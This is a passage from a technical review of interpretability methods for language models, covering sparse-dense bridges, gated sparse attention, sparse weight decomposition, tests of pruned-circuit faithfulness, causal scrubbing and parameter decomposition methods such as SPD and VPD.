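1. The translation error, which is the normalised squared difference between the encoder's output and the sparse activations, plus the same for the decoder's output and the dense activations.
2. A dense-to-sparse term. Run the dense model up to the bridge, encode its activations and finish with the sparse model. The term is the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the dense model's own.
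3. A sparse-to-dense term, which does the same with a run that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

The KL terms matter because a translation can have a small squared error and still lose a detail that later layers need. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, and choosing the sparse or dense version of each gives 2⁸, or 256, mixed models. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of these, but they use only those that switch between the sparse and dense models once.

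They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model's circuit and carrying the change over to the dense model. They subtracted the channel's activation on the actual prompt from its activation on a contrasting prompt. They then multiplied the difference by the channel's row in the bridge, rescaled to account for the size of each model's activations, and by a steering strength between 0 and 1. Suppose the channel is 3 on the actual prompt, after a double quotation mark, and −1 on the contrasting prompt, after a single one. The difference is −4, so if the rescaled row has an entry of 0.5 for some dense channel, steering at full strength lowers that channel by 2.

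In the first experiment, the chosen channel distinguished single from double quotation marks just before the sparse model's last attention layer. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a double-quoted string and steered the model towards a single-quoted one, which steeply raised its probability of closing the string with a single mark.

The second experiment used another sparse model, bridged to the same dense one. The task was to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". A channel before the last MLP layer was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. Steering this channel on a "return True" prompt made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

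The circuit in these experiments belongs to the sparse model. Steering shows that it can identify a direction the dense model uses, but the dense model could compute the quotation type in another way. The sparse-to-dense loss also makes steering more likely to succeed, because it trains the decoder to produce activations from which the dense model can make its usual predictions. On quoted strings, the decoder therefore has to convey the type of mark in a form the dense model can use, however the sparse model computes it. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't claim to have shown that the two models' circuits match.

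They suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on text relevant to one concern, such as deception or refusal. This would not explain the whole dense model, but it might still help in arguing that the model is safe.

### Training attention heads to link fewer tokens

Draye and colleagues change the dense model itself. Standard attention gives every earlier token a positive weight, so each head passes on at least a little information from all of them. They illustrate the problem with two small transformers trained on two-digit addition, both of which add correctly. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spreads across all positions. The other model was trained with a penalty on attention links, and each digit of its answer attends to the matching input digits in the first layer, and to the carry in the second layer only when there is one.

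To get a similar effect in an existing language model, they give each head an on/off gate for every pair of tokens. The gate opens with probability σ(q · k), where q is one token's query, k is the other's key and σ squashes the product to a number between 0 and 1. If A is the matrix of gates, the head outputs

[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose a head with d = 64 can attend to two tokens, whose products with the query are 3 and −3. Standard attention gives them weights of about 0.68 and 0.32. The first gate opens 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. When only the first is open, the head passes on 0.68 of the first token's value and nothing from the second.

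This layer uses the same weights as standard attention, so Draye and colleagues can load a pretrained model and continue training. They minimise

the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ.

In practice, training works with the sum

expected number of open gates + λ(prediction loss − τ).

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this sum and adjusts λ to raise it. If the loss is above τ, λ grows and training focuses more on lowering the loss. If the loss is below τ, λ shrinks and training closes more gates. The researcher therefore chooses an acceptable loss, τ, instead of a penalty strength. Draye and colleagues also add a term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's, which made training more stable.

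| Model | Original loss | Target τ | Final loss | Attention links left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

A head reading 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links from a token to itself or an earlier one, so 0.22% of them is about five. The paper describes the original loss as preserved, but the table shows increases of about 0.02 and 0.05 nats. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept roughly the same scores on several standard benchmarks.

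Training took about two weeks per model, on one H100 GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo. The training texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Draye and colleagues leave open how well the method would work on tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

### Smaller circuits after training

To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues patched each component separately, ranked the components by their effect on the logit difference, and added them to the circuit in that order until it recovered 90% of the difference. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. They repeated the test on IOI and Greater-Than with GPT-2, and on longer IOI prompts and Python documentation with OLMo. On these tasks, the original models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads and 5.4 to 97 times as many attention edges as the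 sparse models' circuits.

An edge is a link between two tokens within one head. A large drop in edges is less surprising than the drop in heads, because training had already removed over 99% of these links and did not directly penalize the number of heads. Draye and colleagues tried zero and mean ablation for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so the models being compared don't always use the same ablation.

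These figures come from ranking the components separately for each sentence. When Draye and colleagues averaged the rankings over a whole task, the sparse models still usually had smaller circuits, but on Greater-Than the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original. They suspect the sparse model uses different heads for different sentences. If so, a small circuit for one sentence is only part of what the model uses for the task.

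The method also helps with attribution graphs, which normally take attention patterns as given. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and identified which heads carried the connections between latents. To account for 90% of a connection, they needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens in the sparse model than in the dense one. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes zero.

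On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from latents for "large" to the answer "small", while the original model needed more than forty. With so few heads, Draye and colleagues could also examine why the heads attended to "large". The queries came mainly from latents for bracketed text, and the keys from latents for "opposite" and "large".

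### Do the dense and sparse models share a circuit?

The circuits may be smaller because further training removed links that the original model didn't need and left its circuit intact, or because it changed how the model does the task. Draye and colleagues' wording allows for both explanations. They write that sparse attention surfaces a "minimal functional backbone" and that training lets a model reorganise its connectivity.

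The sizes of the circuits don't show which of the two accounts is correct. On the repeated string of letters, the sparse model's 9 heads could all be among the original's 61, or some could have a different function than they had in the original. The sparse model's heads show the usual pattern of induction heads more cleanly, which is consistent with either account.

Draye and colleagues aim to make the model's computation simpler. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to use a simple algorithm, so even a perfect description of a dense model could be too complicated to understand. They therefore think it is better to change the model until it has a simple circuit.

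The opposing view is that an explanation of a changed model need not explain the original. The sparse model's circuit for a particular answer could include heads or links that the original OLMo-7B doesn't rely on for that answer. Similar losses don't rule this out, since the two addition models gave the same answers with very different attention patterns.

I would divide these approaches by which model people go on to use. A developer could replace the original OLMo with the sparse one for a small loss in accuracy, and its circuits would then describe the model in use. This is less realistic for weight-sparse transformers, because they need so much more compute to run. But only attention is sparse in Draye and colleagues' models. The MLP layers stay dense, so researchers still need transcoders or something similar to interpret them.

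### Splitting a weight matrix into sparse factors

Yan and colleagues try to stay closer to the original model. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. A set of new units lies between A and B. Unit i reads the layer's input h through column i of A and writes to the output through row i of B. For example, a unit with three edges might read two inputs with weights 2 and −1 and write to one output with weight 0.5. If the inputs are 3 and 4, the unit's activity is 2 and it adds 1 to the output.

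SWD minimises

average of ‖hW − hAB‖², subject to at most K nonzero entries in A and B together.

The average runs over activations from a sample of text, so the method uses its limited number of nonzero entries to fit the inputs the model actually receives. Finding the best A and B exactly isn't feasible, so Yan and colleagues use an algorithm from model compression. It fixes one matrix while it fits the other, keeps only the largest entries, and then swaps the matrices' roles. At the end, it freezes the pattern of zeros and refits the remaining values of one matrix.

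They first replaced one matrix in the eighth MLP layer of GPT-2 small (counting from zero) and later one in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared SWD with transcoders and with a modified version of VPD, which learns to split a matrix into rank-one parameter subcomponents. The original VPD didn't reproduce the model's predictions closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

| Method | Tokens, GPT-2 small | Change in loss | Tokens, Qwen3.5-27B | Change in loss |
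|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWD | 16,384 | +0.0009 | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Narrow transcoder | 2.05 million | +0.0005 | 134 million | +0.0004 |
| Wide transcoder | 2.05 million | +0.0010 | 67 million | +0.0007 |
| Modified VPD | 4.19 million | +0.0009 | 200 million | +0.0018 |

SWD reached a similar loss with less than 1% of the other methods' data. The table compares data use rather than computing time, and for Qwen it covers only one matrix in a very large model, where even a poor replacement might do little harm.

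SWD can also work without text, by making AB as close as possible to W. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this version's relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that uses text. But its predictions were worse, because some of its accuracy was on inputs that the model rarely receives.

### How small are the circuits?

To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues score each unit by multiplying its activity by the gradient of the task score, counting only positive results. They keep the top units and fix the others at their averages over the task's prompts. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they instead fix the top units and leave the rest alone.

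On IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and a pronoun task, SWD used fewer edges than transcoders and modified VPD to reach the same levels of task performance and necessity. Switching to zero ablation didn't change the result for GPT-2, and SWD also did better on the three tasks tested on Qwen models.

Part of this advantage comes from how edges are counted. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a unit connected to everything has 3,840 edges. SWD divides about 1.18 million nonzero entries among 768 units, an average of 1,536 edges each. It would therefore have fewer edges in total even with twice as many units as a method whose units connect to everything. But 1,536 edges per unit is still far too many to read one by one, compared with nine edges in the whole circuit for closing strings.

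Yan and colleagues checked that splitting a matrix isn't enough by itself. They tried two exact factorisations of the same matrix, one of them using random directions for B. Both had dense factors and needed more edges than SWD to reach the same task performance.

The researchers replace one matrix, and the rest of the model keeps running, including every attention head. The IOI circuit in this test is therefore only the part of one MLP matrix that helps with IOI.

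### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, keeping the equivalent of 32% of the original number of weights. The errors accumulated and the loss rose to 3.90. They brought it down to 3.44 by training the nonzero values on ordinary text while keeping the zeros fixed.

For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with nearly the same number of nonzero weights, and it reached a loss of 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but SWD's figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The sparse model had completed only 58% of its planned training. Almost a third of its weights were nonzero, so it was far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models.

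On Greater-Than and the pronoun task, the two models' circuits were broadly similar in quality. On IOI and Python documentation, removing SWD's circuits hurt its performance, while removing the sparse model's circuits had little effect. However, Yan and colleagues searched only the sparse model's MLP neurons, and the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 consists mostly of attention heads, so the search could have missed the parts that mattered.

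The extra training also makes this replacement less useful as an explanation of GPT-2. The training objective was to predict text and had no term for matching GPT-2's predictions, so a value could change in a way that lowered the loss but made the replacement less like GPT-2.

The single-matrix version more plausibly describes the original. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues edited GPT-2's original matrix using the inputs that one SWD unit reads. On "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the logit of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, multiplying the odds of "down" over "left" by about 1.24. Predictions on seven unrelated prompts hardly changed. An edit using a random unit had larger side effects for the same gain, but an edit built directly from the prompt's activations did better than the one using the SWD unit.

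Reproducing a matrix exactly doesn't determine which units to study. The two exact factorisations that Yan and colleagues used as controls reproduce every output of the original matrix but divide it into different units. SWD's units can also change with the text sample, the starting values and the number of nonzero entries allowed. Yan and colleagues therefore treat their circuits as explanations tied to a task and a procedure, and don't claim the circuits are unique or complete.

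## A test of whether pruned circuits show what the model does

Gao and colleagues judge their training method largely by the circuits that pruning extracts, so a fault in the pruning could make their models look more interpretable than they are. In 2026, Drori checked for such a fault by training his own weight-sparse transformers, repeating their main experiment, and comparing the circuits with the models they came from.

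Earlier studies gave him reason to be suspicious. Researchers had masked parts of image models with random weights and got good performance on vision tasks, though the models had never been trained to do them. A commenter on his post thought this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that would learn a task well if trained by themselves. The commenter argued that anyone who sorts through enough scrap metal will find something that works as a screw, and that this doesn't make real screws uninformative. Drori replied that lottery tickets still need training, whereas the random weights in the studies he cited were never changed, and the commenter conceded the point.

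### Three tasks in simple English

Drori trained four two-layer models on two billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in simple English.

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are non-zero | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense model) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

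The first task is to choose a pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". The second is a simplified version of IOI, in which the pronoun has to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the third, the model has to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. For this task, Drori kept only sentences that the dense model already punctuated correctly with some confidence.

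The main result mostly held up. The sparse models generally had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss, but on the punctuation task only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Drori did not give the models equal numbers of non-zero weights.

The circuits were also easy to read. In the simplified IOI circuit, an attention head attends most strongly to the beginning of the prompt, where the first name is. One of its value channels responds to male names and another to female names. Together they make the head's output on one residual channel positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male. A positive output lowers the score for "him". Drori took all the activations in this account from the pruned model, then checked whether such accounts also fit the full model.

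### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

For his first test, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answers made no sense. After a male name the next word had to be "is", and after a female name it had to be "when", as in "when rita went to the woods, when". He then pruned a sparse model to do this altered task.

Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the required word. The model never learned to continue stories this way, so the circuit can't explain anything it does. The search had assembled a new ability from existing parts. Even the narrowest sparse model has thousands of nodes, so the search can choose from an enormous number of 30-node subsets.

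The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which Drori found somewhat reassuring. But a low loss and a small number of nodes are still much weaker evidence than they seem that a circuit shows what the model does, because pruning can produce a circuit as small as 30 nodes for a task the model has never done. Researchers could run a nonsense version of each task as a control and measure how much smaller the real circuit is.

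### Missing attention and changed roles

The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task has a different problem. All its attention nodes belong to one head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, as we'd expect. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the pruned model it attends equally to all the tokens.

The pruned head still works because its remaining value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose one of eight tokens is a male name, and a value channel is −4 at that token and 0 at the others. If the full model's head gives the name 90% of its attention, this channel outputs −3.6. The pruned head gives each token an eighth of its attention, so the channel outputs −0.5. The sign is still right, so later parts of the circuit can tell a male name from a female one. Drori says the original model could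 not have worked this way, and someone studying only the circuit would never learn that the head attends mostly to the name in the full model.

Other nodes remain in the circuit but respond to different things than they did before pruning. One node in the first layer is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned IOI circuit. This can happen even though pruning doesn't change any weights, because a node adds up many inputs and pruning removes some of them. For example, a node might get −2 from one input when the name is female and +2 from another input for any name. The sum is 0 for female names and 2 for male ones. If pruning removes the second input, the node is −2 for female names and 0 for male ones.

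In this first case, the node's activation is higher for male names than for female ones both before and after pruning, so it may be passing on the same information from a different baseline. Drori's other two examples are worse. At the last token, one node in the pruned IOI circuit encodes the gender of the first name and directly lowers the score for "him". In the full model, its activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name. A node in the punctuation circuit separates questions from statements after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question or a statement. Neither node can be doing in the full model what it does in the pruned circuit, and the necessity test of Gao and colleagues can't detect this mismatch.

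### Seventy-seven circuits and two rules

Drori's last test was whether a circuit behaves like the model on slightly different prompts. He pruned for the simplified IOI task using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders. Two rules then give the right pronoun every time:

- Use the gender of the first name.
- Use the opposite of the second name's gender.

Both rules give "him" on "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". If we replace Mia with Alex, who is male in this dataset, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her".

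For this test, Drori used the model with 3,072 channels and compared only the probabilities of "him" and "her". The full model is correct on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones. It can't be relying on the second rule alone, which would get every same-gender prompt wrong. It might use that rule a little, which would explain the eight-point difference.

Drori then ran the pruning 100 times, each time with a different starting mask and prompt order. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, the target Gao and colleagues usually use. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so pruning had found only the second rule in those runs. Others among the 77 did well on these prompts.

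The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues also differed from one search to the next, but they worked about equally well on each other's prompts. Drori's circuits reached the same target on the same prompts with the same settings, but some give opposite answers on new prompts. Pruning to match the full model's predictions, as Edge Pruning does, probably wouldn't fix this by itself, because both rules agree with the model on nearly all the prompts Drori used for pruning.

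### How layer normalisation helps a small circuit

Layer normalisation, which divides a token's vector by its overall size, may be part of the explanation. The models apply it one last time just before computing the logits. Drori found that pruning shrinks the vector entering this final normalisation, so the normalisation scales it up more than it does in the full model.

Suppose that in the full model 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that raises the correct word's score, for a total of 5, and the whole vector has a size of 10. After normalisation, the component in that direction is 5/10, or 0.5. A pruned circuit keeps only five of these nodes, which contribute 0.5, but pruning also removes most of the rest of the vector, reducing its size to 1. The component after normalisation is again 0.5, so the circuit gets the full model's score with a tenth of the nodes that produced it.

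To prevent this, Drori saved the number each normalisation step divides by in the full model and reused it in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then give only 0.5/10, or 0.05. With the divisors fixed, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

The effect on same-gender prompts was less clear. Fixing the divisors made the circuits generalise better in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the one with 1,024, which surprised Drori. He still thinks fixing them is right in principle. He also warns that he first searched for the best pruning settings for each model and task, then used them in all 100 runs. One model may have had lucky settings and the other unlucky ones, so the runs are less independent than they look.

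### The pruning, or the sparse weights?

Drori blames the pruning algorithm. He says his results have little to do with whether weight-sparse training is promising, since a model can have simple connections even if a particular pruning algorithm misrepresents them. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests single weights without choosing a task or pruning a circuit, so its evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on this algorithm, but the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits does. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to score well on it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

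One difference between Drori's method and the original may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues fix a removed node at its average activation, but Drori set it to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter was surprised by this, having generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, although they would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. He takes this as a warning about scoring circuits by the tradeoff between size and loss, since setting nodes to zero improved that tradeoff but may have made his explanations worse.

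The four tests therefore don't show that the circuits published by OpenAI are wrong. Those circuits came from deeper models trained on code. The bracket-counting circuit also correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model, a kind of test that many of Drori's IOI circuits failed. But both teams used nearly the same search, and Gao and colleagues also retuned its settings for every combination of model and task, over 32 rounds of eight pruning runs. That gives the search many more chances to find a circuit that scores well for the wrong reasons.

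Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness". They defend it partly by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help it. This is reasonable for a set of nodes chosen without looking at the score. But pruning searches for the sets that score best, so it can find the rare cases where an unusual state helps. Drori's nonsense task suggests that such cases aren't hard to find, at least with zero ablation.

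A better measure is hard to design. Drori tried ranking every node by how much the task loss rises without it, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits he looked at scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on most tokens and had no clear meaning, and he suspects they only keep the activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. He wasn't convinced that a circuit should score lower for leaving them out.

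### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues think that full confidence in a circuit will require some form of causal scrubbing. This test comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It swaps activations in every way that should be harmless if a hypothesis about the model is true.

In one example, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, node D computes whether at least one of these is true, and nothing else matters. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so we should be able to run the model on one input and give A its activation from the other. We should also be able to change the third number freely, or change the second number wherever it feeds into A.

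The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each node that the hypothesis includes, it picks a random input that agrees with the original one on what the node is supposed to represent, and repeats the process for the nodes before it. Everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant gets its activation from an unrelated input. All the swaps happen in the same run, and the result is usually expressed as

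(loss with shuffled labels − loss after the swaps) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss).

If these losses are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the hypothesis recovers 1.2/1.5, or 80%, of the model's performance.

Plausible explanations often do badly on this test. The standard account of induction heads recovered 35% in a small model, and 86% after Redwood Research added several more routes for information. In a model that checks whether brackets balance, a hypothesis about what three heads contribute to the output and how they compute it recovered 72%. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that even the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

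The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an example of why a swap can reveal more than an average. A model trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2, but falls back on M3 when M2 is switched off. If we set M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 appears not to matter. If we instead give M2 its value from another input, M3 doesn't take over, and the wrong value makes the model's answer worse.

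Causal scrubbing could have shown that Drori's circuits that use the second name don't match the full model. The hypothesis for these circuits would be that the first name is irrelevant, so the test would replace it with a random first name wherever the model reads it. The full model relies on the first name, so its answers would often become wrong. This works only if the hypothesis traces the computation back to the names. If the hypothesis were only that some node represents "the opposite of the second name's gender", the test could not distinguish this from "the first name's gender", because the two always agree on the prompts used for pruning. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation.

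False hypotheses can also pass because errors on different inputs offset each other. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that should output whether two bits differ but always outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. Under the false hypothesis that the model outputs the second bit, the test can choose the first bit at random, and the model is still right half the time. The hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score, although looking at individual inputs would reveal the error.

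Drori thinks the test is on the right track but may be too strict. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* rejected that complaint, arguing that a true hypothesis implies that the swaps are harmless. Few researchers have adopted the test. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later blamed this partly on the work of implementing it and partly on how bad it makes explanations look. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and his team gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the test. Another researcher replied that the test had been useful on small models, where an existing account of modular arithmetic held up well.

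### Removed nodes that cancel out

Lucius Bushnaq, who works on parameter decomposition, commented that his team had seen similar problems when pruning its own graphs. He wrote that in a very large graph, a search that is free to choose which nodes to remove can get almost any result with very few nodes left. The removed nodes may all matter to the model, but the effects of removing them can cancel out in a way that produces the right answer. He suspected that recent work on circuits made of neurons had the same problem, though he had not checked.

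On this view, fixing the normalisation closes only one of many loopholes. Bushnaq proposes testing the circuit while removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside it, instead of removing all of those nodes at once.

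## Parameter decomposition: making ablation part of the training objective

Bushnaq's proposed test resembles the way his team trains its decompositions. They split a model's weights into many parts that add up to the original weights, and choose the parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. Removing any combination of the other parts should leave the model's output on that input unchanged.

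This approach, called parameter decomposition, limits how many parts the model needs on each input. Its training objective doesn't directly penalize connections between parts, so two parts that the model needs on the same input can interact in any way. Jacobian SAEs, Drori's masks and weight-sparse training all limit connections instead.

### Components chosen by attribution

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and layers, a single component could still hold all of them. Removing that component should change the model's answers on prompts that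 use this fact, but not on others.

The components have to meet three requirements. They must add up to the original weights, which is called faithfulness. The model should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few independent directions. We learn little about mechanism from faithfulness alone, because countless sets of components add up to the same weights, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 9 − 4. The other two requirements have to pick out a useful set.

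At each training step, the program runs the original model and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up only the k components with the largest estimates, runs the model with that sum as its weights, and trains these components to reproduce the original output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small models whose parts they believed they knew. One was the model from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has a column for each feature, and only the columns of active features matter, so the right components are the five columns. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, can find at most two components here because the matrix has only two rows.

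Another toy model had 50 neurons and learned to approximate x + max(0, x) for 100 separate inputs, so each neuron had to help with several inputs. APD found a component for each input. Braun and colleagues then removed half the components at random. The output barely changed unless they removed the components for the active inputs, which made the error rise sharply. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, so removing them caused errors when that input was active.

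Braun and colleagues argue that SAEs are a poor starting point for finding small circuits, partly because a larger dictionary adds connections even if the layer's computation is simple. They suggest that a component in parameter decomposition can itself count as a circuit, because it consists of the weights that carry out a step of the computation. This avoids the problem in a different way from a Jacobian penalty.

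APD was impractical for real models. Each component took as much memory as the whole model, and the results depended heavily on k, the number of components in use, which nobody would know in advance. Gradient estimates of the effect of removing a component can also be badly wrong.

### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper and more stable method, SPD. They write each weight matrix as

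W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to the layer's output along one direction, u. If the dot product of the input and v is 4 and u is (0.5, −1), the subcomponent adds (2, −4) to the output. Storing a subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for a full matrix of that size. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

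Gradient attributions and k disappear. SPD instead trains small networks to predict the causal importance, g, of each subcomponent on each input. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should do no harm. The program then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

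The mask therefore follows the uniform distribution U(g, 1). If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays intact. If g is 0.6, the program keeps between 60% and 100% of it, and if g is 0, the program can keep anywhere from none to all of it.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictions together. One penalty grows as the masked model's output departs from the original model's, and another grows as the subcomponents' sum departs from the original weights. A third penalty, the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents for some positive p, pushes the importance values g down. Without it, training could set every g to 1 and remove nothing.

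In subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning, a mask of zero always removes a part completely. In SPD, the learned number only sets a lower limit on the mask, so the model has to work whether an unimportant subcomponent is absent, present or partly present. SPD also predicts importance separately for each input instead of learning one mask per task.

On the toy model with five features, the subcomponents had the right directions and were less than 1% too short on average. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of that model. On this version, SPD found the five columns plus two subcomponents that add up to the identity matrix, while APD failed.

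In the model with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per input, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that the model needs together on almost every input. The SPD result suggests that the matrix works as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a badly chosen k. However, a strong enough penalty on importance made SPD split the matrix into about 100 pieces too, with worse reconstruction. The researchers later found that this splitting largely disappeared when they changed a detail of the training program that had let masks fall slightly below zero.

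Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025) used SPD to recover a known circuit, the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy version of induction. They also decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small. But nobody applying SPD had measured whether the results held up under ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### When removed parts cancel out

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added such ablations to the training objective, a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). To see the problem it addresses, suppose that on some input, three parts of a model contribute +1, +3 and −3 to a score.

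| Parts that remain | Score |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Only the part that contributes 1 | 1 |
| The parts that contribute 1 and −3 | −2 |
| The parts that contribute 1 and +3 | 4 |

A search that removes all the unwanted parts at once would find a one-part circuit with a perfect score. But the model's score also depends on the other two parts. Removing only the +3 part changes it from 1 to −2, removing only the −3 part changes it to 4, and removing half of the +3 part changes it to −0.5.

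VPD requires every subset of parts that includes all the important ones to reproduce the model's output, and this also applies when parts are only partly removed. In the example, the first part can't be the only important one, because two of the subsets that include it give the wrong score, so all three parts have to count as important.

Random masks can miss this kind of problem when there are many parts. Suppose there are 100 supposedly unimportant parts, half contributing 0.1 and half −0.1. Their contributions sum to zero in the full model, and with random masks between 0 and 1 the sum typically stays within about 0.3 of zero. Removing only the 50 positive parts changes the sum to −5. To find such combinations, VPD adjusts the masks by gradient ascent to increase the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. It trains the subcomponents against these adversarial masks as well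 as random ones.

The rule also affects whether explanations of single inputs can add up to an explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each producing the right output for that text. The model would need only one component per text, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. VPD's rule excludes it because the components for other texts would disrupt the output whenever they were left in. The rule also means that if one set of components explains one prompt and another set explains a second, the two sets combined must work on both prompts.

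However, the rule doesn't ensure that an explanation includes backups. In the OR gate with inputs A and B, if both are active and A counts as important, the output is 1 regardless of how much of B remains. The penalty on importance therefore favours leaving B out, and the choice between A and B is as arbitrary as it was in ACDC and Edge Pruning.

VPD also adds a penalty for subcomponents that are often necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed strongly along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way. If a subcomponent is fully necessary on n tokens in a batch, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is 25.4 for one subcomponent that is necessary on eight tokens, but totals 18.6 for two subcomponents that are each necessary on four of them, so training favours separating the jobs.

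### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a varied collection of text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token.

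A single eight-layer transformer predicts the importance of all the subcomponents from the language model's activations. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. This network isn't part of the explanation of the language model, but it determines which subcomponents appear in the explanation for each input.

The original model's loss is 2.71 nats per token. With every subcomponent fully present, the loss is 2.72, so the subcomponents reproduce the original weights well. When Bushnaq and colleagues used the importance values as masks, which removes everything unimportant, the loss rose to 2.99. The original model had reached that loss after 9.4% of its training, so the 205 subcomponents leave out a good deal of what it learned.

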